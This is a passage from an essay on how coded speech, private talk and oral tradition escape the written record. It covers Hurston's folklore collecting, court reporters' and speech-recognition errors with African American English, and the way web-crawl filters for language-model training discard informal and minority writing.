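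Such mistakes become more common when coded uses are rare. Half the sentences in the test by Kruk and colleagues contained a dog whistle. Suppose instead that only 2 per cent of posts containing a certain word use it as code, and that a model classifies 85 per cent of both coded and ordinary uses correctly. In 10,000 posts, it would find 170 of the 200 coded uses but also flag 1,470 of the 9,800 ordinary ones. About nine in ten flagged posts would be ordinary uses, which matters a great deal if a moderator or government acts on the result.

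### Why codes change once outsiders understand them

Coded language that relies on secrecy stops working when outsiders learn the code, and coded language that relies on deniability weakens when too few people believe the denial. In 1988 a television advertisement supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a black man convicted of murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who mentioned Horton that year were on average extremely conservative, but those who mentioned him later were more liberal. The later speakers were presumably criticising the advertisement. Someone who only counted mentions of his name would have treated both groups as using the same dog whistle.

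Software can force coded language to change faster than public criticism does. "The platform learns," Klug explained in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, so users move to new words, images or gestures. When his team searched TikTok for its 70 terms, three brought up no videos, only reminders of the rules or a crisis line number, evidently because TikTok had identified what those terms meant.

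More obscure wording can help users avoid detection, but it can also make their meaning harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of coded misinformation about COVID-19, written at five levels of disguise. The models detected the more heavily disguised examples less often, but also understood them less well. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show how well a community with shared knowledge would have understood the examples. But any writer who wants a large audience faces a similar trade-off.

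Scott argued that when subordinate people gain power, they may stop using code and say openly what they had only hinted at. Other codes, like "unalive", stop marking insiders because outsiders start using them too.

Some words stay in use but take on a new coded meaning. The glossary listed "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but Kruk and colleagues found people on Reddit using it for liberals who supported gay and transgender rights. They saw such shifts far more often in informal posts than in speeches to Congress. A reader therefore needs to know when and where someone wrote a coded word, because its meaning may vary by forum and year.

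## Speech and oral culture that never became text

Zora Neale Hurston, a black American writer and anthropologist, grew up in Eatonville, a black town in Florida where men gathered in the evenings on a store porch to swap stories, which they called lies. When her family sent her to the store, she dawdled to hear more. She went back in the late 1920s to write the stories down. In *Mules and Men* (1935), she explained why white collectors had learned so little from people like her neighbours.

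Zora Neale Hurston wrote that Native Americans met a stranger's curiosity with silence, while black southerners offered "feather-bed resistance". They seemed to welcome questions but deflected them with laughter and pleasantries. A white visitor left satisfied with the answers, knowing too little about the people he had questioned to notice what he had missed. Hurston imagined one of them reasoning, "He can read my writing but he sho' can't read my mind."

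Later readers can see the gap left by a refusal to answer, but they can't tell from a folklorist's notebook that a charming story was a feather-bed answer, told to get rid of him.

Hurston also met resistance, and her first collecting trip, in 1927, failed even though she was a black southerner and had the backing of Franz Boas, the leading anthropologist in the United States. In her autobiography she blamed the careful accent she had acquired at Barnard College. The next trip went better, partly because people in Eatonville still thought of her as Lucy Hurston's daughter and cared little about her diploma or her Chevrolet.

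Hurston also had to please outsiders, including a rich white patron, Mrs R. Osgood Mason, who paid for the second expedition. In a foreword to the book, the literary scholar Arnold Rampersad writes that Hurston may have substantially embellished some of the tales and perhaps invented a few. White readers found the book humorous, exotic and unthreatening, according to an essay by Susan Meisenhelder that the writer Magdalena Zurawski cites. Hurston may therefore have practised feather-bed resistance herself.

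### Brer Rabbit among slaves and in print

Many of the stories black southerners told were about tricksters, weak characters who outwit stronger ones. In *The Trickster in African American Literature*, Trudier Harris retells one in which Brer Rabbit, stuck in a bucket at the bottom of a well, persuades Brer Fox that the moon's reflection in the water is a block of cheese. Fox jumps into the other bucket, and his weight carries him down and Rabbit up.

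In *Black Culture and Black Consciousness* (1977), the historian Lawrence Levine read such tales as both revenge and advice. Slaves could enjoy seeing a small animal humiliate a large one and learn how to deal with someone stronger. In reading notes on the book, Cameron Blevins stresses the lessons the tales held for their listeners. Levine also pointed out that the tricks closely resembled what slaves did. Planters and other observers recorded that slaves feigned illness, pretended to misunderstand orders and put rocks in their cotton baskets to meet the quota.

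Most white Americans first met Brer Rabbit through Joel Chandler Harris's *Uncle Remus*, published at the end of 1880. Harris, a white journalist from Georgia, made the narrator an elderly former slave who remembers slavery fondly and tells the tales to a little white boy. Harris acknowledged in his introduction that black storytellers had a reason to make the weakest animal the hero, but the setting made that easy to forget. Trudier Harris thinks readers concentrated on the imaginary animals and overlooked the violence with which the smaller one took revenge.

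The tale Uncle Remus, an old man, tells to amuse a child could have much the same words as the one slaves told each other. But among slaves, the fox could stand for someone they all knew.

In other tales, which have no animals, a slave called John gets the better of Old Master in almost every contest. According to Trudier Harris, collectors noticed these tales only from the 1880s, and scholars generally believe that slaves had hidden them from prying researchers. The late date doesn't prove this, since some of the tales may have originated after emancipation, when it was safer to make fun of a master. Whatever the reason, the John tales are missing from the earliest collections, which do include tales about the rabbit.

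### What a written tale leaves out

Calvin Daniels told Hurston a John story on her first day back. Old Master sends John to the spring for water at night, which John dislikes. A bullfrog jumps, and John drops the pitcher and runs home shouting that a monster is after him. Old Master says there is no such thing and orders him back. John refuses and describes a creature that had eyes like balls of fire and was sitting down when it was standing up.

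In print, this could equally be a joke about John being afraid of a frog or about John acting terrified to get out of a night errand, with a master who believes him because he has never disobeyed before. Hearing Daniels's voice and when his friends laughed might have shown which it was. Hurston wrote elsewhere that the black southerner's laugh "has a hundred meanings", but a transcript can record only that somebody laughed.

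Written versions of oral tales also leave out the occasion of their telling. Hurston kept more of it in *Mules and Men* than most collectors did. She reports that Daniels came early because he wanted to get to a party in the next settlement, and that his friend James Moseley insisted on gingerbread before telling the next tale. Some scholars have found the book too journalistic because of such scenes, but the scenes show who was listening.

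A storyteller can stop when the wrong person walks in or change the ending to suit the listeners, whereas a book preserves only one of many tellings and is open to anyone who can read it. Harris's versions became so well known that many readers took them for the originals.

The American scholar and Jesuit priest Walter Ong argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing changes how people think. In his account, people without writing have to think in memorable forms, so they repeat themselves, rely on set phrases, tie ideas to familiar situations and often argue in the form of a contest. Writing lets people separate words from the speaker and examine them, which Ong thought made abstract analysis possible.

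His critics doubted that writing itself had such effects. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learned a local script at home without going to school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that these people did better at certain tasks similar to their everyday uses of the script, but that literacy alone did not improve their abstract reasoning in general. Most of the broad differences were associated with schooling. The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan, who worked on oral literature in Africa, objected that speech and writing nearly always mix.

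Moseley's story supports Finnegan. In it, a man who drowned in the Johnstown flood goes to heaven and bores the angels with his account of the flood, then tells it to Noah, who replies that the man has seen no water at all. American newspapers covered the 1889 flood widely, and Noah comes from the Bible, so a tale passed on by word of mouth drew on at least one written source and probably two. Ong's description of what happens to spoken words on a page is still useful without his claim about two kinds of mind.

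### A catalogue of the world's stories

The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue tried to measure values from oral tradition in "Folklore" (2021). They used a catalogue by the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin that shows which of more than 2,000 motifs, such as recurring episodes or images, appear in the published stories of roughly 1,000 societies. They had software and human readers classify the motifs, then compared the results with surveys and ethnographic records.

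Societies whose stories show men as dominant and women as submissive have tended to give women a lower position, both in the past and today. People are now more trusting and more prosperous where the stories more often punish tricksters. The patterns also held among children of immigrants, whose families may have kept telling the stories after leaving the country.

A punished trickster would be hard to interpret in the stories of black Americans under slavery. A society of equals may punish cheats in its stories because cheating hurts neighbours, but slaves could admire a character who cheated his owner.

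The published record also depends on which stories collectors obtain. Suppose that two societies each tell 30 stories in which the trickster gets away with it and 30 in which he is punished. In the first, people tell a visiting folklorist all of them. In the second, people trust the folklorist less and hold back half of the stories in which the trickster gets away with it. The trickster is then punished in 50 per cent of the published stories from the first society and 67 per cent of those from the second, so the second seems less tolerant of cheating.

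Michalopoulos and Xue checked the catalogue against known facts about the societies' surroundings and social organisation, and found that it matched them well. This is good evidence that the stories carry information, but weaker evidence about the values in them, which people may have more reason to hide from a folklorist than a story about an earthquake. An analyst can adjust for the number of books published on each society, but that number doesn't show what people kept back.

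### The Philadelphia court reporters

In a courtroom, witnesses answer questions and a professional takes down every word. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how well this transcription works for African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In "he be working", for example, "be" means that he usually works. In "I been did my homework", a stressed "been" means that the speaker finished it long ago.

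Nine native speakers of the dialect from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Twenty-seven court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool, heard every sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and then paraphrased it in standard English, although paraphrasing is not part of their job. The reporters said the sound was better than in court and the voices were like those they heard at work.

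On average the reporters got 82.9 per cent of the words right. Their certification requires at least 95 per cent, so they made more than three times as many errors as the standard allows. They got 59.5 per cent of the sentences entirely right. Even someone who got 95 per cent of words right, with errors scattered at random, would get only about 74 per cent of six-word sentences entirely right.

In 31 per cent of the 2,241 transcriptions, errors changed the account of who did what, when or where. In a blog post about the study, Jones and Kalbfeld quote the sentence "he don't be in that neighborhood", which one reporter took down as "We going to be in this neighborhood". A witness who had said that a man wasn't in the neighborhood would appear in the record as announcing a plan to be there.

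The paraphrases were worse. The post says in one place that reporters paraphrased 33 per cent of sentences correctly and in another that they failed on 77 per cent, so one figure is wrong or the two were counted differently. Either way, the reporters misunderstood most of what they heard, sometimes even when they wrote every word correctly.

Black reporters were not significantly more accurate than white ones, and several Black reporters stressed that they didn't talk like that themselves. Sharing the speaker's race was not enough, just as it had not been for Hurston on her first trip.

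In some ways the task was harder than court reporting, because the reporters heard isolated sentences without the context of a case and could not ask anyone to repeat them. The researchers also compared the reporters' accuracy with the certification standard rather than with their accuracy on other voices. But the reporters fell far short of that standard, and their errors followed the dialect's grammar and accent. Unlike the writers who invented dialect spellings for former slaves' speech, these reporters were trying to write exactly what they heard.

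The study grew out of the trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin, a black teenager, in Florida. Martin's friend Rachel Jeantel had to defend herself in court against a statement in her deposition transcript that she said she had not made. Jones and the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King listened to the tape, and all concluded that the transcript was wrong. Few witnesses have linguists to check the recording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers opposed bringing in interpreters for speakers of the dialect and wanted court reporters tested on it for certification.

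### Speech recognition

Software now does much of the world's transcription. Engineers usually score it by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with a wrong one, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number the speaker said. One court reporter heard "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man". Of the four words spoken, the reporter replaced two and dropped one, an error rate of 75 per cent.

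The error rate counts mistakes regardless of how much they change the meaning. A program that drops "not" from a twenty-word sentence scores 5 per cent, and so does one that writes "a" for "the". Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, add that the measure assumes a single correct transcript. Where a dialect has no standard spelling, or speakers switch languages mid-sentence, several transcripts may be equally correct, and a program can score worse for not matching the one the testers chose.

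In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for the black speakers and 19 per cent for the white ones. Markl and McNulty (2022) explain in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that the companies had too little African American English in their training data. Another study from 2020 found that Google's system handled the habitual "be" poorly. If a program turns "I be in my office at 7.30" into "I'm in my office at 7.30", a statement about the speaker's routine reads as one about a single morning.

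The systems also made more errors with men than with women, and the difference was larger among black speakers. The men used more non-standard forms. Markl and McNulty also describe earlier work in which programs did better with newsreaders than with people in unplanned conversation. Programs like these would therefore record a tenant more accurately when he is choosing his words with his landlord than when he is talking to his friends.

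Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, so these error rates are out of date. Cunningham and colleagues still give 35 per cent for African American speech and 5 per cent for standard American English, but they took both figures from earlier work and ran no new tests. The figures therefore don't show how far the gap has narrowed in the systems people use in 2026. To find out, researchers would have to test current systems on the same set of recordings from both groups, preferably ones the companies could not have trained on.

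### Languages with many speakers and little text

Court reporters worked in languages that had a writing system, but about 3,000 living languages probably have none. The 2021 edition of Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of languages, listed 7,139 living languages and recorded a writing system for 4,065 of them. Most of the unwritten languages have few speakers, so the share of people who speak one is much smaller than the share of languages that are unwritten. Some languages may also have a writing system that few people use, for instance one that a missionary devised to translate the Bible.

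Few languages have much text online. Wikipedia has editions in just over 300 languages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) cites a survey of 143 digital platforms and tools that found only 33 languages had full support.

Khanna and Li compared how strong each language is among its speakers with how much of it exists online. They concluded that about 2,000 languages, or 27 per cent, have millions of speakers and almost no digital presence. That can't be right, because only about 400 languages have even one million speakers. They counted languages above the median for strength and below it for digital presence, and the median language has only a few thousand speakers. Their percentages also put 60 per cent of all languages above the median for strength, which is impossible. The standard versions of the programs they used to identify languages on web pages recognise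 fewer than 200, so a page in most other languages would not count.

Their opening example is sounder. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, over 200 times as many as Icelandic, which has about 320,000. Yet each language's Wikipedia has tens of thousands of articles, so Icelandic has well over a hundred times as many per speaker.

Javanese has its own script and a literature many centuries old. But schools and offices in Java mostly use Indonesian, the national language, so people who speak Javanese at home often write in Indonesian. A corpus may therefore contain plenty of text by Javanese people but very little of what they say at home.

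Javanese vocabulary also marks deference. Speakers use a plain level called *ngoko* with friends and a polite one called *krama* with superiors and strangers, and many everyday words differ between the two. A large collection of text in *krama* would therefore mainly show how people speak to those they must respect.

### Training on recordings

Some recent projects collect speech directly instead of relying on written text. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no speech recognition system had covered before. In Meta's own tests, the largest model got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of the languages. African Next Voices, a project by researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in 2025, much of it about farming, health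 and education. In February 2026 Google released WAXAL, a collection of recordings in 21 African languages.

Recordings keep the pauses, tone and laughter that a transcript loses, and a model that learns from sound could in principle use them. But speech recognition turns the sound back into text, so whoever writes the reference transcripts still decides how a dialect is written. A recording session also doesn't recreate the setting in which people talk among themselves. Someone who describes her maize crop for a dataset has agreed to speak to strangers on a subject they chose, and unless her community controls the recording, she can't tell who will hear it. Her recording gives a model more data on her language, but she has no more reason than Hurston's neighbours had to share what she says in private.

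## Which speech web crawls and filters keep

Developers of language models often start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages, and discard most of it before training. Each step excludes different people's words.

Suppose a hotel cleaner notices that her manager keeps cutting hours from her pay slip. She can complain to a workmate in the laundry room, message a group chat or post on a public forum. Only the forum post can enter a corpus of web pages, and a filter may still remove it.

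### Before the crawler arrives

Roughly a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and many who do write only to people they know. Those who write in public are not typical of the rest. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite 2016 figures showing that 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. They also note that women and people from rural areas are underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors.

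More than three billion people use WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. If a cleaner complains there, no crawler can collect what she writes. Messaging groups probably contain much of the backstage talk that people now type, but outsiders cannot count it.

Common Crawl's software follows links between pages. It does not log in to websites, and it skips those whose owners ask crawlers not to visit. It therefore misses private Facebook groups, members-only forums and most chat servers. The pages it can reach also change over time. In 2023 Twitter, now X, began hiding most conversations from visitors without an account, and in 2024 Reddit shut out most crawlers while selling access to Google and OpenAI. A company's corpus might now include a Reddit post by the cleaner that a university's corpus lacks.

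*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers had made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google's patent website supplied more text than any other site, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers were also among the 25 largest sources. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted, and 51.3 per cent were in the United States. India hosted only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, since an Indian website may use an American server.

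### Pages that do not look English enough

Corpus builders use language identification programs to pick out pages in the language they want. C4's makers kept a page only if such a program gave it at least a 99 per cent probability of being in English. If the cleaner mixed English and Spanish in her post, as she might when talking to workmates, the page could fail this test.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose pages filters remove, using 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The researchers tested four language identification programs and six quality filters on another page from each site. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

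Some of the low-scoring pages mixed languages or carried translations. Others were in English but contained names of people, places and products that lowered their scores. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four programs after the researchers allowed for topic and length. The sample left out any page that one of the programs had already rated as unlikely to be English, so the true losses may be larger.

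### The blocklist behind C4

C4's makers also removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove a page about hotel guests who ask cleaners for sex.

Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 made with and without the blocklist. They estimated which variety of English each page was in, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

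The list removed a lot of pornography, but it also removed pages about medicine, science, law and politics. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by vocabulary, the largely sexual groups held only 31 per cent of them. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

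Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same model to look for African American English in 12 corpora. In C4 they counted 447,032 such pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 per cent. Even without the blocklist, only about one page in 900 counted as African American English.

The model is also unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out. They recognised features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts with the model's lowest confidence scores, but in only 23 per cent of those with its highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The figure of 42 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how much black people's writing the blocklist removed. A separate program provides better evidence that it removed some. The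 program searched for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them became less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-made. Others came from companies whose social media accounts imitated black speech to sell something. Advertisers want crawlers to find their pages, so imitations of backstage talk may enter a corpus more easily than the talk itself.

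### How quality filters judge writing

A quality filter is a rule or classifier used to decide which crawled pages are good enough to keep. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

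They then compared the average scores of 968 schools with census data. Scores were higher in cities and in places with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect was small. A doubling of home values, for example, was associated with a rise of one percentage point. Combining the effects, the researchers estimated that a school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county if its area also had a share of graduates 50 percentage points higher and homes worth four times as much. All the factors they measured explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

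The students' topics made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" took off 5. The filter did not give reliable news outlets higher scores than unreliable ones. The cleaner's post would be short, begin with "I" and ask whether the same thing had happened to "you", so this filter would probably score it low wherever she lived.

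*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect when developers use Wikipedia as their standard. The filter then mainly keeps neutral, fairly formal, third-person text in standard American English.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters favoured individuals over organisations. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay editors. One set of rules, which the developers of the model Gopher had used to remove very short or repetitive pages, rejected 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Many of the organisations were shops whose pages contained little but product names. Quality filters therefore remove a good deal of commercial text, so people writing about their own lives make up more of what remains.

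Among individuals, people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. When the researchers removed the 10 per cent of pages that a Wikipedia-based filter scored lowest, they lost 20 per cent of the pages by dental assistants and 20 per cent of those by women who called themselves "momma". But a precarious worker is unlikely to have a website about herself, so these results may not apply to the cleaner. The researchers also tested each filter alone, while developers usually apply several in a row.

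### What recent filters do to minorities

Outsiders often cannot check how companies filter their training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention how the developers had kept harmful text out of the data.

They then tested seven known filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people listed in the Wikidata database. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that three of the filters removed.

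| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Quality, by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality, by similarity to popular web pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the word list but not of the quality filters, which removed far more text and cut mentions of men more. After the strictest quality filter, women's share of all mentions would rise from about 21 to 25 per cent.

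A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reported that the same list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It also reported that the list flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, which is partly why they look alarming. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list flags 50 of each 100. Its rate would be 50 per cent for both groups, but it would remove 0.5 per cent of all sentences about the first group and 5 per cent of those about the second. The audit therefore does not show what share of all sentences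 about transgender people or Central Americans a developer would lose.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. This suggests that the filters remove a lot of harmless text, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Both studies also counted mentions rather than authors. A sentence about transgender people may have been written by a transgender person, a newspaper or someone who wants to restrict transgender people's rights.

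Deas and colleagues tested how 16 automated filters treat dialect. On pages from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, 13 of the 16 were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. But the researchers relied on a model to identify the dialect. They used only pages where the model was at least 80 per cent sure, yet in C4, another web collection, annotators had confirmed less than a third of such pages as African American English. Some of what the filters rejected may therefore have been mislabelled text, such as lists of musicians' names.

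In another test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics instead of relying on the model to find the dialect on web pages. Most filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But few transcripts of such conversations are online, so they suggested that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of a corpus more than filtering does.

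A strict filter can still make a large difference. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages from the FineWeb corpus that a classifier rated as educational. African American English made up 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the share. The dialect model's mistakes affect both figures, and an educational filter would also remove many of the lists that the model mistook for dialect, which would account for some of the drop.

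Some filters favor informal writing. The filter for the DCLM corpus was trained partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the resulting corpus has more varied and conversational styles than FineWeb-Edu. But those posts are explanations for strangers who vote on them, so they resemble a friendly teacher's speech more than a cleaner's talk with her workmates.

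*SLAyiNG* (2025) compared how well a language model predicted queer slang with the scores that quality and toxicity filters gave to sentences containing it. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. Quality filters may therefore be the main reason such slang is scarce in training data. But rare and informal words are hard to predict anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that filtering is the cause.

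Researchers also disagree about how much filtering helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl and concluded that training is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models trained for several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of pages did better than models trained for one pass over a larger, less filtered set.

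If the first result holds more widely, developers could keep more informal writing with little loss. But they may see no benefit in doing so. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests of language models resemble exams and contain hardly any African American English, so a developer who discards the dialect is unlikely to see a lower score.

### A new corpus for Pashto

About 60 million people speak Pashto, mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but language models have had little Pashto text to learn from. For *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) assembled 1.25 billion words from 39 sources, about 40 times as many as in an earlier web collection. Rahman reports that 87.8 per cent of the corpus is news and general web text, most of it formal, and that the corpus contains no conversational social media.

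More than a third of the documents come from the Pashto services of Radio Azadi, Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, which foreign governments fund wholly or in part. These broadcasters can report complaints about the Taliban that people in Afghanistan cannot safely publish, so the corpus contains more than the rulers' version of events. But journalists decide which complaints to report and how to word them.

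Rahman kept a document only if at least 70 per cent of its words were in the script he associated with Pashto. Judging by his counts, this rejected about a quarter of the documents, though he gives the figure as 18.6 per cent. The filter removed pages that switched between Pashto and English, and would also remove Pashto typed in Latin letters. His character range also covers Urdu and Dari, so a formal page in either language could pass while an informal page in Pashto failed.

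He then removed exact duplicates, which made up 11.1 per cent of the documents that had passed the script filter. This usually removes agency reports and legal notices that many sites repeat, so it may increase the share of personal writing. But people also copy songs, prayers and protests. If 1,000 workers post the same complaint word for word, only one copy will remain, and a reader of the corpus can't tell that 999 others agreed. None of these filter studies measured whose speech is lost most often this way.

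To test the corpus, Rahman trained an existing language model further on part of it. The model became slightly better at recognising names of people, places and organisations, but no better at detecting offensive social media posts. He attributed the second result to the lack of informal text in the corpus, and 3,651 of the word forms in those posts never appear there. However, the model had already scored about 94 per cent on the posts, so it had little room to improve.

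The same problem is likely in other languages whose speakers write formally but talk in dialect. Most Arabic speakers use a local dialect at home and Standard Arabic in official writing. *AQL-Lite* (2026) cut 885 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic web text to 215 billion, and one of its steps classifies pages by dialect. Such a step can keep dialect or remove it, depending on the balance the developers want.

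### Backstage talk on open pages

Anyone can now read some kinds of talk that people used to keep among themselves. The communication scholar Catherine Squires offered a useful way to sort it in a 2002 article, "Rethinking the Black Public Sphere". She distinguished three kinds of public:

- An enclave hides its ideas from dominant groups to avoid punishment, while its members argue freely inside. This is the closest to Scott's hidden transcript.
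- A counterpublic takes its arguments to outsiders, for example through newspapers and demonstrations.
- A satellite public keeps to itself because it wants its own institutions, and joins wider debates only now and then. One of her examples was the Nation of Islam.

Crawlers can reach counterpublics most easily, because campaigners want strangers to read their websites. A satellite public may put its newspaper and sermons online but keep its meetings closed. An enclave should leave almost nothing for a crawler to collect, unless its members talk on an open page that they expect outsiders to ignore, or somebody later publishes their conversation.

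Workers' forums often combine an enclave with a counterpublic. On Turkopticon, a website founded in 2008, people who do small paid tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk review those who hire them. They write mainly to warn one another, but the employers can read the reviews. Many workers on Reddit likewise complain about their managers. Like the Captain Swing labourers, they state their views openly under false names. A crawler can collect their complaints if the site allows it.

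Black Twitter, a loose network of black users, also had more than one audience. A joke could depend on knowledge that only other black users were likely to have, while a hashtag carried a protest to everyone. Even when anyone could read a post, its author wasn't necessarily writing for outsiders.

Memoirs bring older backstage talk into corpora. Frederick Douglass described what he and his friends had meant by their songs, and his autobiographies are now in the public domain. But he wrote for strangers after he escaped, and the friends who stayed behind left no memoirs.

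Leaked or confiscated messages are less guarded, since their writers did not expect the public to read them, but they are also more likely to come from people with power. The Pile, a well-known training corpus, includes the Enron emails, which American regulators published. Managers wrote many of them. Regulators and newspapers are seldom interested in a cleaner's messages to her workmates. Other publicly available backstage talk comes from groups hostile to minorities, such as the users of Stormfront, so a corpus with a lot of backstage talk would not necessarily tell us much about subordinate groups.

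### Whether the web mainly records the public transcript

The corpora that researchers have been able to examine consist largely of writing for strangers, such as news, reference works, patents and company pages. Most of this is not the public transcript in Scott's sense, which is what subordinates and those with power over them say to each other openly, as a tenant and landlord do. The evidence shows that formal public writing crowds out informal talk, but not that web corpora are full of deference.

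Backstage talk is probably missing from web crawls more because people keep it private than because filters remove it. In an invented example, workers make 10,000 remarks to one another about their employer, while the employer makes 100 public statements about how it treats them. A crawl can collect the public statements, but not the remarks that the workers keep private.

| Step | Workers' remarks | Employer's statements |
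|---|---|---|
| Made | 10,000 | 100 |
| Typed | 1,000 | 100 |
| On an open page | 50 | 100 |
| Crawled | 25 | 80 |
| Kept after filtering | 12 | 60 |

The workers produce 17 per cent of what remains. If the developers used no filters, that share would rise only to 24 per cent. If the workers instead put half of their typed remarks on open pages, and the crawlers and filters worked as before, it would rise to 67 per cent.

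No one knows how much backstage talk reaches the open web or how much of it developers discard. The filter studies recorded a page's dialect, the writer's town or occupation, or the people a sentence mentioned, but not whom the writer was addressing or whether a reader could punish her. To measure this, researchers could take a random sample of pages from Common Crawl before any filtering, ask people from the groups concerned to judge who wrote each page and for whom, and then follow the pages through each filter. To estimate how much backstage talk never reaches the web, they would also need people to share conversations they had chosen to keep private.

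## What language models learn about less powerful groups

Nobody can say how much backstage talk a model's training text contained, but researchers can compare the model's answers with what members of a group say about themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did this for 16 groups in the United States in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They also asked outsiders to imitate the groups, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders' imitations.

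### Members, outsiders and models

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey respondents, because asking a model to answer as a blind person is cheaper than finding blind people to ask. Wang and colleagues tested how well the models substitute for people. The groups they studied included Black, white and Asian people, men, women and non-binary people, three generations, and people with impaired vision. They recruited 3,200 people online and, for each group, collected 100 answers to each question from each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small open model whose developers had left moralising answers out of its training data.

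One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two others were about political topics, such as immigration, on which the groups' opinions differed most. The researchers then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on the wording, the meaning and a five-point rating of each answer. To compare meanings, a program turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that had similar meanings.

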